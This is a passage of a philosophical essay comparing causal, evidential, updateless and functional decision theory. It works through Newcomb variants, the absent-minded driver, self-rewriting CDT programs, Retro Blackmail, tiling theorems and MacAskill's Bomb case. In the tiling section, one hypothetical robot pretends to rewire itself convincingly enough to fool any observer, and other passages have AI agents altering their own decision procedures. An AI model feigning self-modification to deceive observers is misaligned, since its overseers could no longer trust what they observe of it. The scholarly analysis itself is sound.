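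The two versions of EDT lead to different choices in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all people have it. The agent can see a doctor, who will remove the parasite if she has it, but the visit lowers her payoff by 4. If she is infected and doesn't go, she will fall ill, which lowers her payoff by 10. If she stays at home and is healthy, she will certainly meet a kitten. If she stays at home and is infected, she has a 20% chance of meeting one, and otherwise she falls ill straight away. Petting a kitten raises her payoff by 1, but 80% of infected people who meet one pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Under both versions she would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that she is infected.

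Using the action version, she calculates that staying at home gives her a 40% chance of falling ill straight away and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten. If she meets one and leaves it alone, she has a 1/21 chance of being infected. Staying at home is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, and she sees the doctor. Using the policy version, she counts in advance the fact that she would leave a kitten alone as evidence that she isn't infected. On Everitt and colleagues' figures, her chance of falling ill straight away drops to 10/31 and staying at home is worth about −3.5, so she doesn't see the doctor.

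The figure of 10/31 depends on an oddity in the model. Someone who falls ill without meeting a kitten has nothing left to decide, but the model gives her a meaningless second choice between "yes" and "no", which she makes at random, and counts only "no" as following the policy. Without this choice, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and she would see the doctor under the policy version too. This is because Everitt and colleagues condition on the agent's future *acts* agreeing with the policy, and someone who never meets a kitten can't break a policy of leaving kittens alone. Conditioning instead on what she would do if she met a kitten would lower her chance of being infected to 20% and make staying at home worth −2. The informal point still holds, but it requires evidence about what she is disposed to do, which her acts may never reveal.

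Ranking policies doesn't guarantee agreement either. In another example, the agent may look into Newcomb's large box before she chooses. With a 99% reliable predictor and an initial 50% chance that the box is full, the values are:

| Policy | Action version of EDT | Policy version of EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
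| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Looking and then taking one box is tied for best on the policy version. But if the agent looks and sees a million dollars, she will rank her remaining options again, and taking both boxes will get her $1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues require a policy that the agent will still prefer at each later step, so she has to avoid looking. A follower of UDT can look, because she never ranks the policies again.

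In this example the best acts and the best policy agree under CDT, but only because the contents of the box are beyond the agent's causal influence from the start. In a third example, before the prediction is made, a follower of CDT pays $300,000 for a contract that penalises her for taking both boxes, because signing and then taking one box is worth $700,000. The model cannot represent a policy that influences the predictor without her performing any act, and this kind of influence produces the conflict in the transparent problem.

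### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make an agent's acts seem to conflict with her policy, even without a predictor. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, compare players who commit to a strategy before a game with players who can reconsider at each turn. The same strategies are stable for both if the players remember everything, but not if they forget. Halpern and Pass also point out that forgetting can be a rational choice when remembering reduces a player's payoff, and that, under natural assumptions, the same strategies are again stable for both if computation reduces the players' payoffs.

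The best-known case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

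If he has to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should plan to continue, for a payoff of 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

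He sets off and reaches an exit. Out of every three trips on which he follows this plan, he will reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice, so he gives a credence of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now picks a new probability of continuing, *q*, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3q. The average is

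3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest when *q* is 1/3. By this calculation, changing to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping 2/3 is worth 1.6. But when he was in the bar, he would have valued a plan to continue with probability 1/3 at only 1. His preferences haven't changed, and he always knew he would reach an exit, yet he now seems to have reason to abandon the best plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), reply that the driver has miscalculated. At an exit, he can decide only what to do there, so he should assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he continues now, he will get 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. If he exits now, he will get 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6. So he has no reason to abandon his plan. No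 other probability makes the two choices equal, since he would rather exit if it were higher and continue if it were lower.

This also explains why the move to 1/3 was odd. The driver imagined choosing for this exit and any later one, but assumed he had followed the old plan at any earlier one. If he were someone who switches plans on reaching an exit, he would already have switched at the first.

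In their response to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the paradox disappears if the driver assumes that changing his mind at one exit won't affect what he does at the other, but they don't see why he must assume this. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed the idea of controlling one's behaviour at the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process convinces the driver that his change of mind is a one-off, when he will face an identical choice later.

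Battigalli (1997), whose position is close to Aumann's, holds that the driver can revise both his present act and what he would do in situations his plan would never have led to. He treats the driver as a team whose members can't easily communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver might forget where he is and yet remember a new decision, just as an officer at the front might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them to fire.

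If the driver can change his later choices too, he needs an exit probability that he would choose again on reconsidering. Piccione and Rubinstein report that the only one is 5/9. Judged from the bar, this plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan is worth.

### Agreement in one direction

The driver got 3/5 by counting each exit he reaches. He could instead count each *trip* once, splitting it equally between the two exits when he reaches both. On the original plan, his credence that he is at the first exit would then be 2/3. Philosophers call the first method thirding and the second halving, after the answers they give in a puzzle about a woman who is woken either once or twice and can't remember how often.

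He also has to decide whether to treat his present choice as evidence of what he does at the other exit. CDT holds the other choice fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry do. EDT, applied to the driver, lets the other choice vary with this one. The four combinations give different advice to someone who has planned to continue with probability 2/3:

| | Count each exit reached | Count each trip once |
|---|---|---|
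| CDT | Keep to 2/3 | Continue for certain (5/3 against 4/3 for leaving) |
| EDT | Switch to about 0.53 | Keep to 2/3 |

An agent who counts exits and also lets her choices vary together gives too much weight to trips that pass both exits. So how she updates has to suit how she evaluates acts.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues study ex ante optimality and the two successful combinations, which they call CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with generalised double halving. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already shown that the driver's case is typical. If a policy is best ex ante, an agent who uses either combination has no reason to depart from it at any point she reaches.

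The explanation differs for each combination. For a follower of CDT who counts every visit, the expected gain from switching to a different act now is proportional to how fast the ex ante value of her policy would rise if she made that act slightly more likely. If her policy is already the best, no such shift can raise its value. A follower of EDT who counts trips supposes that she makes the same change every time she is in this situation. This amounts to switching to another policy, which can't be better if her current policy is already the best.

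A policy may not be the best one even if CDT endorses each act it recommends. Suppose someone picks a letter on Monday and again on Tuesday. She gets $10 if she picks A both times, $5 if she picks B both times, and nothing if the letters differ. On Tuesday she won't remember Monday's choice, and she can't tell which day it is. If her policy is to pick B, a follower of CDT sees no reason to change, because picking A while the other choice stays at B would leave her with nothing. A follower of EDT switches to A, because she expects to pick the same letter on both days.

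But EDT doesn't help her if she can tell the days apart and has forgotten Monday's letter. Tewolde and colleagues assume that she uses her new choice only in situations she can't tell apart from the present one, and Monday and Tuesday are now different situations. So she expects to pick B on the other day and sticks with B today, which gets her $5. If she could remember Monday's letter, she would match it on Tuesday. Foreseeing this, she would pick A on Monday and get $10.

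So the best policy passes every check of its individual acts, but a worse policy can pass them too. A split theorist can point out that a forgetful agent can be content with the best policy without UDT, because CDT with suitable beliefs is enough. A defender of the unity view can reply that being content with a policy doesn't help the agent find it.

Even when the driver's acts agree with his policy, he may value his prospects differently at an exit than he did in the bar. If he counts exits, he values them at 1.6 when he reaches one, up from 4/3 in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop driving, which he had thought fair before he left. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes between gains in ex ante utility and gains that an agent calculates from her current situation onwards, and recommends the ex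 ante measure for teams and artificial agents. That measure is also easier to work with, because the usual beliefs are undefined at points an agent was certain she would never reach.

### Two numbered copies

Wei Dai revised UDT because of the same gap between checking acts and finding the best policy. In his example, the two numbered copies each get $10 if they pick different letters. In his first version of UDT, each copy considers only which letter to output when it sees its own number.

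Copy 1 has no good way to answer. If it treats copy 2's choice as unknown, A and B each have an even chance of matching, so each is worth $5. If it assumes that copy 2 will do whatever it does, each is worth nothing. Either way, it has no reason to prefer one letter. If it settles ties alphabetically, it picks A, and copy 2 picks A by the same reasoning.

The revised theory has each copy compare complete policies:

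| If numbered 1 | If numbered 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two policies worth $10 are still tied. But both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy. If they break it alphabetically, copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B. If they each tossed a coin instead, they would choose different policies half the time and could then pick the same letter.

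This case differs from the transparent boxes because neither copy has to do anything that looks bad at the time of acting. If copy 2 is going to pick B, then picking A is copy 1's best act by any theory's standards. Copy 1 needs a reason to expect copy 2 to pick B, and the shared choice of a policy provides one. If both copies instead pick at random with equal chances, each act is still justified when judged separately, since the two letters are then equally good, but this policy is worth only $5.

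The example is therefore good evidence that an agent who can't communicate with her copies needs to think about policies, but it doesn't show that the best policy can make an otherwise irrational act rational. A split theorist could recommend that the copies use UDT to coordinate and still judge each choice by CDT.

### An agent who might be a simulation

The results about forgetting suggest a way for followers of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent facing the two boxes and fills the large one if and only if the simulated agent takes it alone. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, just as the driver can't tell which exit he has reached.

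Suppose she cares about the money that the original receives, and let *c* be her credence that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the large box. If she isn't, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

With one original and one simulation, *c* might be 1/2, and one-boxing is better by $499,500. It is better whenever *c* is above 1/1,001.

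The same reasoning works for the full transparent box, if the simulated agent also sees a full box. It even works in the coin-toss game if, on heads, the predictor simulates the agent seeing tails. When the agent sees tails, she then thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If she is the simulation, agreeing to pay earns $2 for the original, and if she is the original, paying costs her $1. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, the same as its ex ante value. Christiano's hitchhiker, who suspected that she might exist only in the driver's mind, had the same kind of reason to pay.

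A follower of CDT who accepts this hasn't changed her theory, because she still counts only what her act brings about. She now thinks her act might bring about the prediction. For predictors who run such simulations, this is a good defence of CDT, because it removes the conflict with the best policy without requiring her to ignore anything she knows.

The defence fails when the predictor uses a method other than simulation. He might read her school reports, give her a questionnaire, or look at what people like her have done before, and he could be right 99% of the time without creating anyone who thinks she is standing before two boxes. The defender can answer that the agent doesn't know the predictor's method and needs only a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that she is simulated. But so small a suspicion is enough only because the small box holds so much less than the large one. If the small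 box holds $900,000, she needs a credence above 47%, and learning about the questionnaire would bring her credence well below that, without changing the ex ante value of being someone who takes one box.

What she cares about also matters. A simulated agent who wants money only for herself has no use for a million dollars that someone else will collect. So if she is selfish, one-boxing would no longer cause anything she wants, whether she is simulated or real.

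Finally, the simulation may lack some detail that she can see, in which case she can conclude that she is real and take both boxes. This would often give her $1,001,000, since the simulated agent lacked that evidence and may have taken one box, but the predictor would then have been wrong about her. To predict reliably by simulation, he must match her situation closely enough that she can't tell whether she is real. So the hard case for CDT is a predictor who she knows is reliable without simulating her. She then has no doubt that she is real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

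Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses a theory called policy-based CDT to try to cover both predictors and simulations. Barnett keeps CDT's causal view of what depends on a choice but applies it to policies, since predictors and simulations respond to how the agent would act. The agent then doesn't need to suspect that she is simulated, but she must refuse to condition on some of what she observes. Barnett defends this refusal as essential for taking predictors into account and useful for giving assurances that others can rely on. A causal theorist who was attracted to the simulation defence because it let her use all her evidence will find this a serious drawback.

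## Whether a theory that recommends its own replacement is at fault

Suppose a follower of CDT expects to meet a predictor who is reliable without simulating anyone, so she has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation. If she can change how she makes choices before the predictor studies her, CDT recommends that she stop following CDT. Defenders of the unity view think this recommendation shows that CDT has failed. Split theorists consider it ordinary good advice, like advising an insomniac not to try to fall asleep.

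### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

Derek Parfit gave the classic treatment of such theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever would make her own life go best. Parfit imagines Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books and works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed. On many days she would be better off resting. But she could bring herself to rest only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her and her life would go worse. So the self-interest theory supports her keeping a desire that regularly leads her to act against her own interests.

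Parfit calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. It is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve those aims less well by successfully doing what it requires, and self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory instead. Parfit argues that a theory can be indirectly self-defeating or self-effacing without failing in its own terms. Kate's aim is a good life, and the advice to keep her desire serves that aim. He also imagines that Satan finds out which moral theory is true and arranges for belief in it to have bad effects, as judged by the theory itself. The theory would then recommend that people believe something else, but it would still be true.

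One of Parfit's cases, which he took from Thomas Schelling, is close to the ones that trouble CDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit thinks that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

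By Parfit's definitions, CDT is indirectly self-defeating for someone who will face the transparent boxes, because being disposed to take both costs her $979,010 on average. It is not directly self-defeating, because taking both leaves her $1,000 richer than taking only one would. A defender of FDT could object that this second conclusion is based only on what the act *causes*. The objection is fair, but it relies on FDT's account of what depends on a choice, so it doesn't show that CDT fails in its own terms.

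### From CDT to its successor

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace what happens to a computer program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself. It will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Events unfold in this order:

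1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

Whatever the program turns itself into at step 1 will then be copied, so its choice causally affects how both players behave. If it stays as it is, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends rewriting.

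Suppose the program missed that chance and has reached step 3. Neither copy can now affect the other. If *p* is the probability that the other will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. CDT now recommends that each copy leave itself unmodified and defect. The program's goals are the same as at step 1, but it can influence less.

Newcomb's problem works the same way, with the predictor's examination in place of the copying. A follower of CDT would therefore turn herself into a one-boxer before the examination but not after it.

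She needn't prepare for each predictor separately. If she can alter herself at a time *t*, the best change by CDT's standard is to adopt a general rule: in every later situation, do what it would have been best to arrange at *t* to do, judged by causal effects from *t* onwards. Her successor, which people often call "son of CDT", always treats whatever her alteration at *t* could influence as open and everything else as fixed.

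This rule has limits. Suppose two predictors are each right 99% of the time. The first uses a scan of her brain from the day before she altered herself, and the second uses a scan from the day after. Her successor takes one box from the second predictor and expects $990,000. It takes both boxes from the first and expects $11,000, because altering herself had no effect on the earlier scan. The first predictor can work out from that scan that she would alter herself and that her successor would still take both boxes from him.

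EDT has a similar problem if its follower knows that she will see into the large box before choosing.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to show how much the successor can lose. They begin with an ordinary blackmailer, a researcher who is honest and can perfectly predict any program whose code he has. He obtains the code of a program that has made a fortune on the stock market. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the program $150 million each. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the program within a day will stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

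Once the virus is released, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. But if the program can rewrite itself before he gets its code, CDT recommends that it become a program that refuses to pay. He then has no reason to release the virus, and the program loses nothing.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the program's *original* code. The program gets a chance to rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He takes this chance into account and works out from the original code whether the program will use it.

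| | Virus released | Virus not released |
|---|---|---|
| Program rewrites itself to refuse | −$150 million | $0 |
| Program leaves itself alone | −$100 million | $0 |

The program's choice has no causal influence on the original code or on what the researcher infers from it. If the program thinks he will release the virus with probability *q*, then by CDT's standard, rewriting itself has an expected cost of *q* × $50 million and no benefit, so it doesn't. It would even pay someone not to install the change, and Soares and Fallenstein put the price at $49 million, just short of the break-even point, if the program is certain that the virus is coming. The researcher foresees this and collects his $100 million. If the program had been going to rewrite itself, he could have worked that out from its original code and would have left it alone.

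Acting earlier wouldn't help the program either. It can't act before its original code exists, so every rule it might adopt on CDT's recommendation has the same weakness. Ranking policies instead of acts doesn't help if the program evaluates policies by their causal effects, because it will still treat the researcher's prediction as fixed. To avoid this, it has to reason that its decision and the researcher's prediction are outputs of the same computation. If it decides to rewrite itself on that basis, so does the program in his calculations, and he never releases the virus.

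A causal theorist can reply that the program might itself be a simulation that the researcher is running, but this doesn't help if the researcher analyses the code without running it. She can also reply that no act available to the program could have prevented the loss. Its programmers could have prevented it, and CDT, applied to their acts, implies that they should have written a program that refuses to pay. On this view, the program was unlucky in its original code, much as someone can be unlucky in her genes. Defenders of FDT will say that only programs that follow CDT have this bad luck.

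### Instability and arbitrariness

Defenders of FDT draw two conclusions from these cases. The first is that CDT is unstable. Most theories allow people to use rules of thumb, but a good rule of thumb approximates what the theory would recommend after full calculation. CDT's successor doesn't approximate CDT. Faced with a full transparent box, an agent who follows the successor deliberately leaves the $1,000, and more careful calculation would not change her choice. To do well by CDT's own standard, a follower of CDT has to be able to alter herself and has to abandon the theory altogether, while a follower of UDT doesn't have to do either.

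Their second conclusion is that the successor is arbitrary. Suppose a woman who follows CDT alters herself on her twentieth birthday. According to these critics, in later elections she will coordinate with friends whose thinking grew similar to hers the summer after her birthday, but not with friends whose thinking grew similar the summer before, or with people who grew up with her and had the same teachers. Yet her birthday has no bearing on voting. The critics add that the attraction of CDT was that it never requires an act that is certain to make things worse. Her successor will perform such acts, so she has given up that advantage. They ask why she shouldn't adopt UDT instead, which has no such exceptions.

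The philosopher sympathetic to CDT who resisted the comparison with Arrow's theorem answers both points by comparing CDT with utilitarianism. Many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, partly because calculating the utility of every act takes a lot of effort and partly because others react badly to people who reason that way, but few think this refutes it. He asks why a theory of rational choice should have to pass a stricter test than a moral theory.

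CDT is self-effacing even for an ideal reasoner, whereas one reason for thinking utilitarianism self-effacing is that people have limited powers of calculation. But the second reason, distrust, applies to ideal reasoners too. If people distrust a utilitarian because she would break a promise whenever it did more good, they will distrust her however well she calculates. They are responding to her disposition, as the predictor does, so the comparison with CDT is a good one. It supports only the modest conclusion that being self-effacing is not decisive evidence against a criterion. The philosopher accepts that it is some evidence.

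He also says that he can't see what is ugly about the successor, and that the elegance of a recommended procedure has little bearing anyway on whether the criterion behind it is correct. This seems right, because a simple criterion can recommend a complicated procedure when the circumstances are complicated. For example, the aim of paying as little tax as the law allows is easy to state, but the best way to achieve it may involve many exceptions and cut-off dates.

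More damagingly, he doubts that the critics have described the successor correctly. Altering only herself won't cause the woman's friends to vote differently, so by CDT's standard she gains nothing from becoming someone who takes their similarity to her into account. Her successor therefore won't coordinate with them, whichever summer they spent together.

He is right about the case as described, in which the friends think alike because the same things influenced them. But altering herself would affect what they did if they took their political views from her, or if they could predict her vote and would match it. So the test is whether something depends causally on what she has made of herself, and her birthday matters only because causes come before their effects. Using it as a cutoff is no more arbitrary than the fact that a vaccination on Tuesday can't prevent an infection on Monday. People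 who think causal dependence is the wrong thing to care about will still object to the successor, but they already had that objection to CDT.

If a criterion must either be self-effacing or sometimes require an act that is certain to make things worse, the philosopher finds the second more troubling. He isn't much swayed by how rare such cases are, but he admits he can offer little besides his intuition.

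His opponents ask what gives the intuition its authority. If "Don't make things worse" is supposed to be useful, they reply that people who live by it do worse in exactly the disputed cases. If it expresses something people value for its own sake, they doubt that people value it at nearly a million dollars. A split theorist can answer that the principle spells out what it is to choose well in a given situation, and so isn't a means to anything. She can also ask what gives authority to the opposing principle, that a theory should recommend itself.

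### Whether UDT recommends itself

No theory recommends itself in every environment. Suppose an eccentric inspects the code of every program and gives $1 million to each one that doesn't run UDT. A program that runs UDT and can rewrite itself before the inspection will find that its best policy begins with replacing itself. The replacement might behave just as UDT would in every other situation and differ only in how it works out what to do. Someone could design a similar environment for any other theory. If recommending its own replacement in some possible environment were enough to refute a theory, we would have to reject them all.

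Defenders of UDT therefore make a more limited claim. They say that its followers have no reason to replace it in "fair" environments, where an agent's success depends on how it behaves and not on the reasoning behind its behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor cares only which boxes the agent would take. (Whether this is the right way to draw the line also matters when people rank theories by how well their followers do.)

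Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to prove a claim of this kind. They say that a property of an agent *tiles* if an agent that has it, along with the other properties the argument assumes, has no motive to change it. They consider this quite a strict condition on a decision theory, and one that CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. UDT seems designed to meet it, but they knew of no published proof that it does.

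Their first result is about the revised version of UDT, in which an agent uses its prior beliefs to choose a complete policy. A robot that is considering rewiring itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so, convincingly enough to fool any observer, and then behave as the rewired robot would have. Under the fairness assumption, two policies that produce the same outward behaviour are worth the same. So for every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good policy without it, and the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent between the two policies, in which case it might modify itself.

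The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption of fairness. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. An agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Real agents can't plan for every possible observation in advance, so a useful theorem should show that an agent can trust its later self without knowing what that self will do.

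They therefore return to Dai's original version of UDT, in which the agent uses its prior beliefs but chooses only its response to the present observation. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as the two numbered copies did, and would then have a reason to modify itself. One could rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. The theorem then follows, but only because the agent believes that its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable" belief.

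Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

- Each self-modifying act changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and can't install a further self-modification.
- Performing such an act is worth exactly as much as pretending to perform it would be if the agent were going to respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that it will always choose by UDT's rule, though it may not know what it will choose.
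- It is certain that the response that looks best when considered separately also belongs to the best *pair* of responses.
- If it supposes that its other response will be the one that belongs to the best pair, without knowing which response that is, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would do.

Under these assumptions, the agent again has no strict preference for modifying itself. This time it trusts its later choices because of what it knows about how it will make them. But the fifth assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and admit that the agent must be able to reason about its own beliefs in ways that are hard to make consistent.

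An agent that follows UDT must act on its prior. But if it can't instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows, its earliest beliefs, formed before it has had time to think, may be close to arbitrary. It could then have a good reason to abandon the policy that is best according to those beliefs.

Demski and colleagues suggest a way to limit the damage, using a version of the coin-toss game with a biased coin and stakes of $10 on tails against $100 on heads. The agent doesn't know the bias, but the predictor lets her watch some practice tosses. Suppose that, on heads, he considers what she would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. Her best policy is then to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the chance of tails is below 10/11. If he instead averages over everything she might have seen, her best policy is to pay regardless of what she saw, even if every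 practice toss landed tails. So a follower of UDT uses her evidence only when the predictor takes it into account. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its further thinking in the same way, acting on them unless there is a specific reason not to. Nobody has yet shown how to build this into a theory of agents with limited computing power.

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats self-modifying acts as a special class that always works, while in the second, any act might disrupt the agent's reasoning. A profile of Demski by MATS, a research mentoring programme, reports that he has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He now studies when one reasoner should trust another if both update on what they learn, where one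 represents human intellectual progress and the other the progress of AI.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript, aims to weaken the fifth assumption. Its first step is sound because the original proof uses that assumption only once, so if the agent's estimate is too low by some small amount, its preference for modifying itself can't exceed that amount. The more ambitious claim, that such errors average out to zero as the agent learns, requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or an obligation to keep experimenting. That claim needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

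Even a fully realistic tiling theorem would not persuade a split theorist, who can already agree that UDT is a good rule to build into a machine. Bad rules can recommend themselves too. Someone who always chose the first option alphabetically, and judged every rule by whether it led to the same choices, would never see a reason to change. To persuade a split theorist, her opponents would need to explain why a criterion of rational choice has to recommend itself when a criterion of right action apparently doesn't. A proof that UDT *fails* to tile would affect the debate more. If agents with limited computing power had good reason to abandon UDT even in fair environments, its defenders could no longer treat self-effacement as a fault of CDT alone. They would also have to reconsider if someone showed, without relying on intuition, why leaving $1,000 in plain view is irrational for an agent who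 sees the million only because she would leave it.

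## Whether a decision problem includes how the agent came to face it

A split theorist who thinks the agent should take both full boxes starts from the agent's present position, in which she can see a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other. Defenders of the unity view start earlier, before the predictor examined her, because someone who would take both boxes would probably not be looking at a million dollars. The two sides agree on the facts of the story but disagree about how much of it belongs to the problem she has to solve.

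### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a case in which starting earlier seems to lead to disaster. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. If he expected her to take Right, he put the bomb in Left. If he expected her to take Left, he put nothing there. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. He has left a note explaining that he expected her to take Right, and that the bomb is therefore in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect. (She also has no use for money, so the dollars have to stand for whatever she still values.)

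If there were no bomb, she would take Left and pay nothing, so her policy matters only for what she does when she sees a bomb. Let *D* be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death.

| On seeing the bomb | Chance that there is a bomb | Ex ante cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Take Right | 1 − 10⁻²⁴ | $100, to within a tiny fraction of a cent |

The two policies tie when *D* is $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷, while the policy of taking Right costs $100. Someone who refused so small a risk to save $100 would also have to refuse to cross roads, which is far more dangerous.

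Taking Left looks absurd when judged as an act. The bomb is there whatever she does, so she loses *D* if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right. CDT and EDT both recommend Right, but a follower of UDT or FDT takes Left and burns. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent who follows the best policy at least leaves with a million dollars. Here she gains nothing, because the policy of taking Left benefits only people who never see a bomb.

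### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent was shown, and a commenter on his post explains why this matters. Suppose the simulated agent was shown an empty Left box. Anyone would take it, so the predictor expects Left, and the real agent's policy for bombs has no influence on whether she sees one. She sees one only if the predictor has made one of his rare mistakes. In those cases, taking Right costs $100 and taking Left kills her, so UDT also favours Right and the conflict disappears.

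For the conflict to arise, the simulated agent must see the bomb and the note. But then the real agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. This gives her a causal reason to take Left, as in the simulation defence of one-boxing, but only if she cares about what happens to the real agent. If she is simulated, she will stop existing once she has chosen, so her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, she will burn if she takes Left. The commenter, who favours UDT, admits that it can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Someone replied that even a selfish agent would have committed herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter thought the agent could answer that she had made no such commitment, and was not sure what to say to that.

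In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog removes the doubt by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she is real.

### Certainty as a constraint

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case and calls it Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks we don't need a theory of expected utility to see this, and that any plausible decision theory has to respect it. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world by saying that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

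The philosopher sympathetic to CDT who defended self-effacing theories relied on a similar principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", which says that it isn't rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. Taken literally, this rules out more than Guaranteed Payoffs does. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know whether the large box is full, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. But taking only the large box leaves her $1,000 poorer than taking both, whether or not the large box is full. If "make" means "cause", followers of EDT violate "Don't Make Things Worse" in this problem, although they respect Guaranteed Payoffs in both Bomb and the transparent problem.

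Some defenders of FDT reject the constraint. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT requires taking Left and maintains that this is the right decision. Others argue that the constraint rules out too much. Parfit's hitchhiker violates it too, because she knows she is safe when she pays the driver. One comment on MacAskill's post gives an example without a predictor. An innocent person who is asked whether she committed a crime does best to say no. But if she always speaks up when she is innocent, her silence will give her away when she is guilty. To keep such secrets without lying, she has to stay silent in both cases, even though denying the crime would be better for her when she is innocent. A causal theorist can usually defend that silence by its effect on how people will interpret the person's next silence, but can't defend taking Left this way, because the agent in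 Bomb is alone in the universe.

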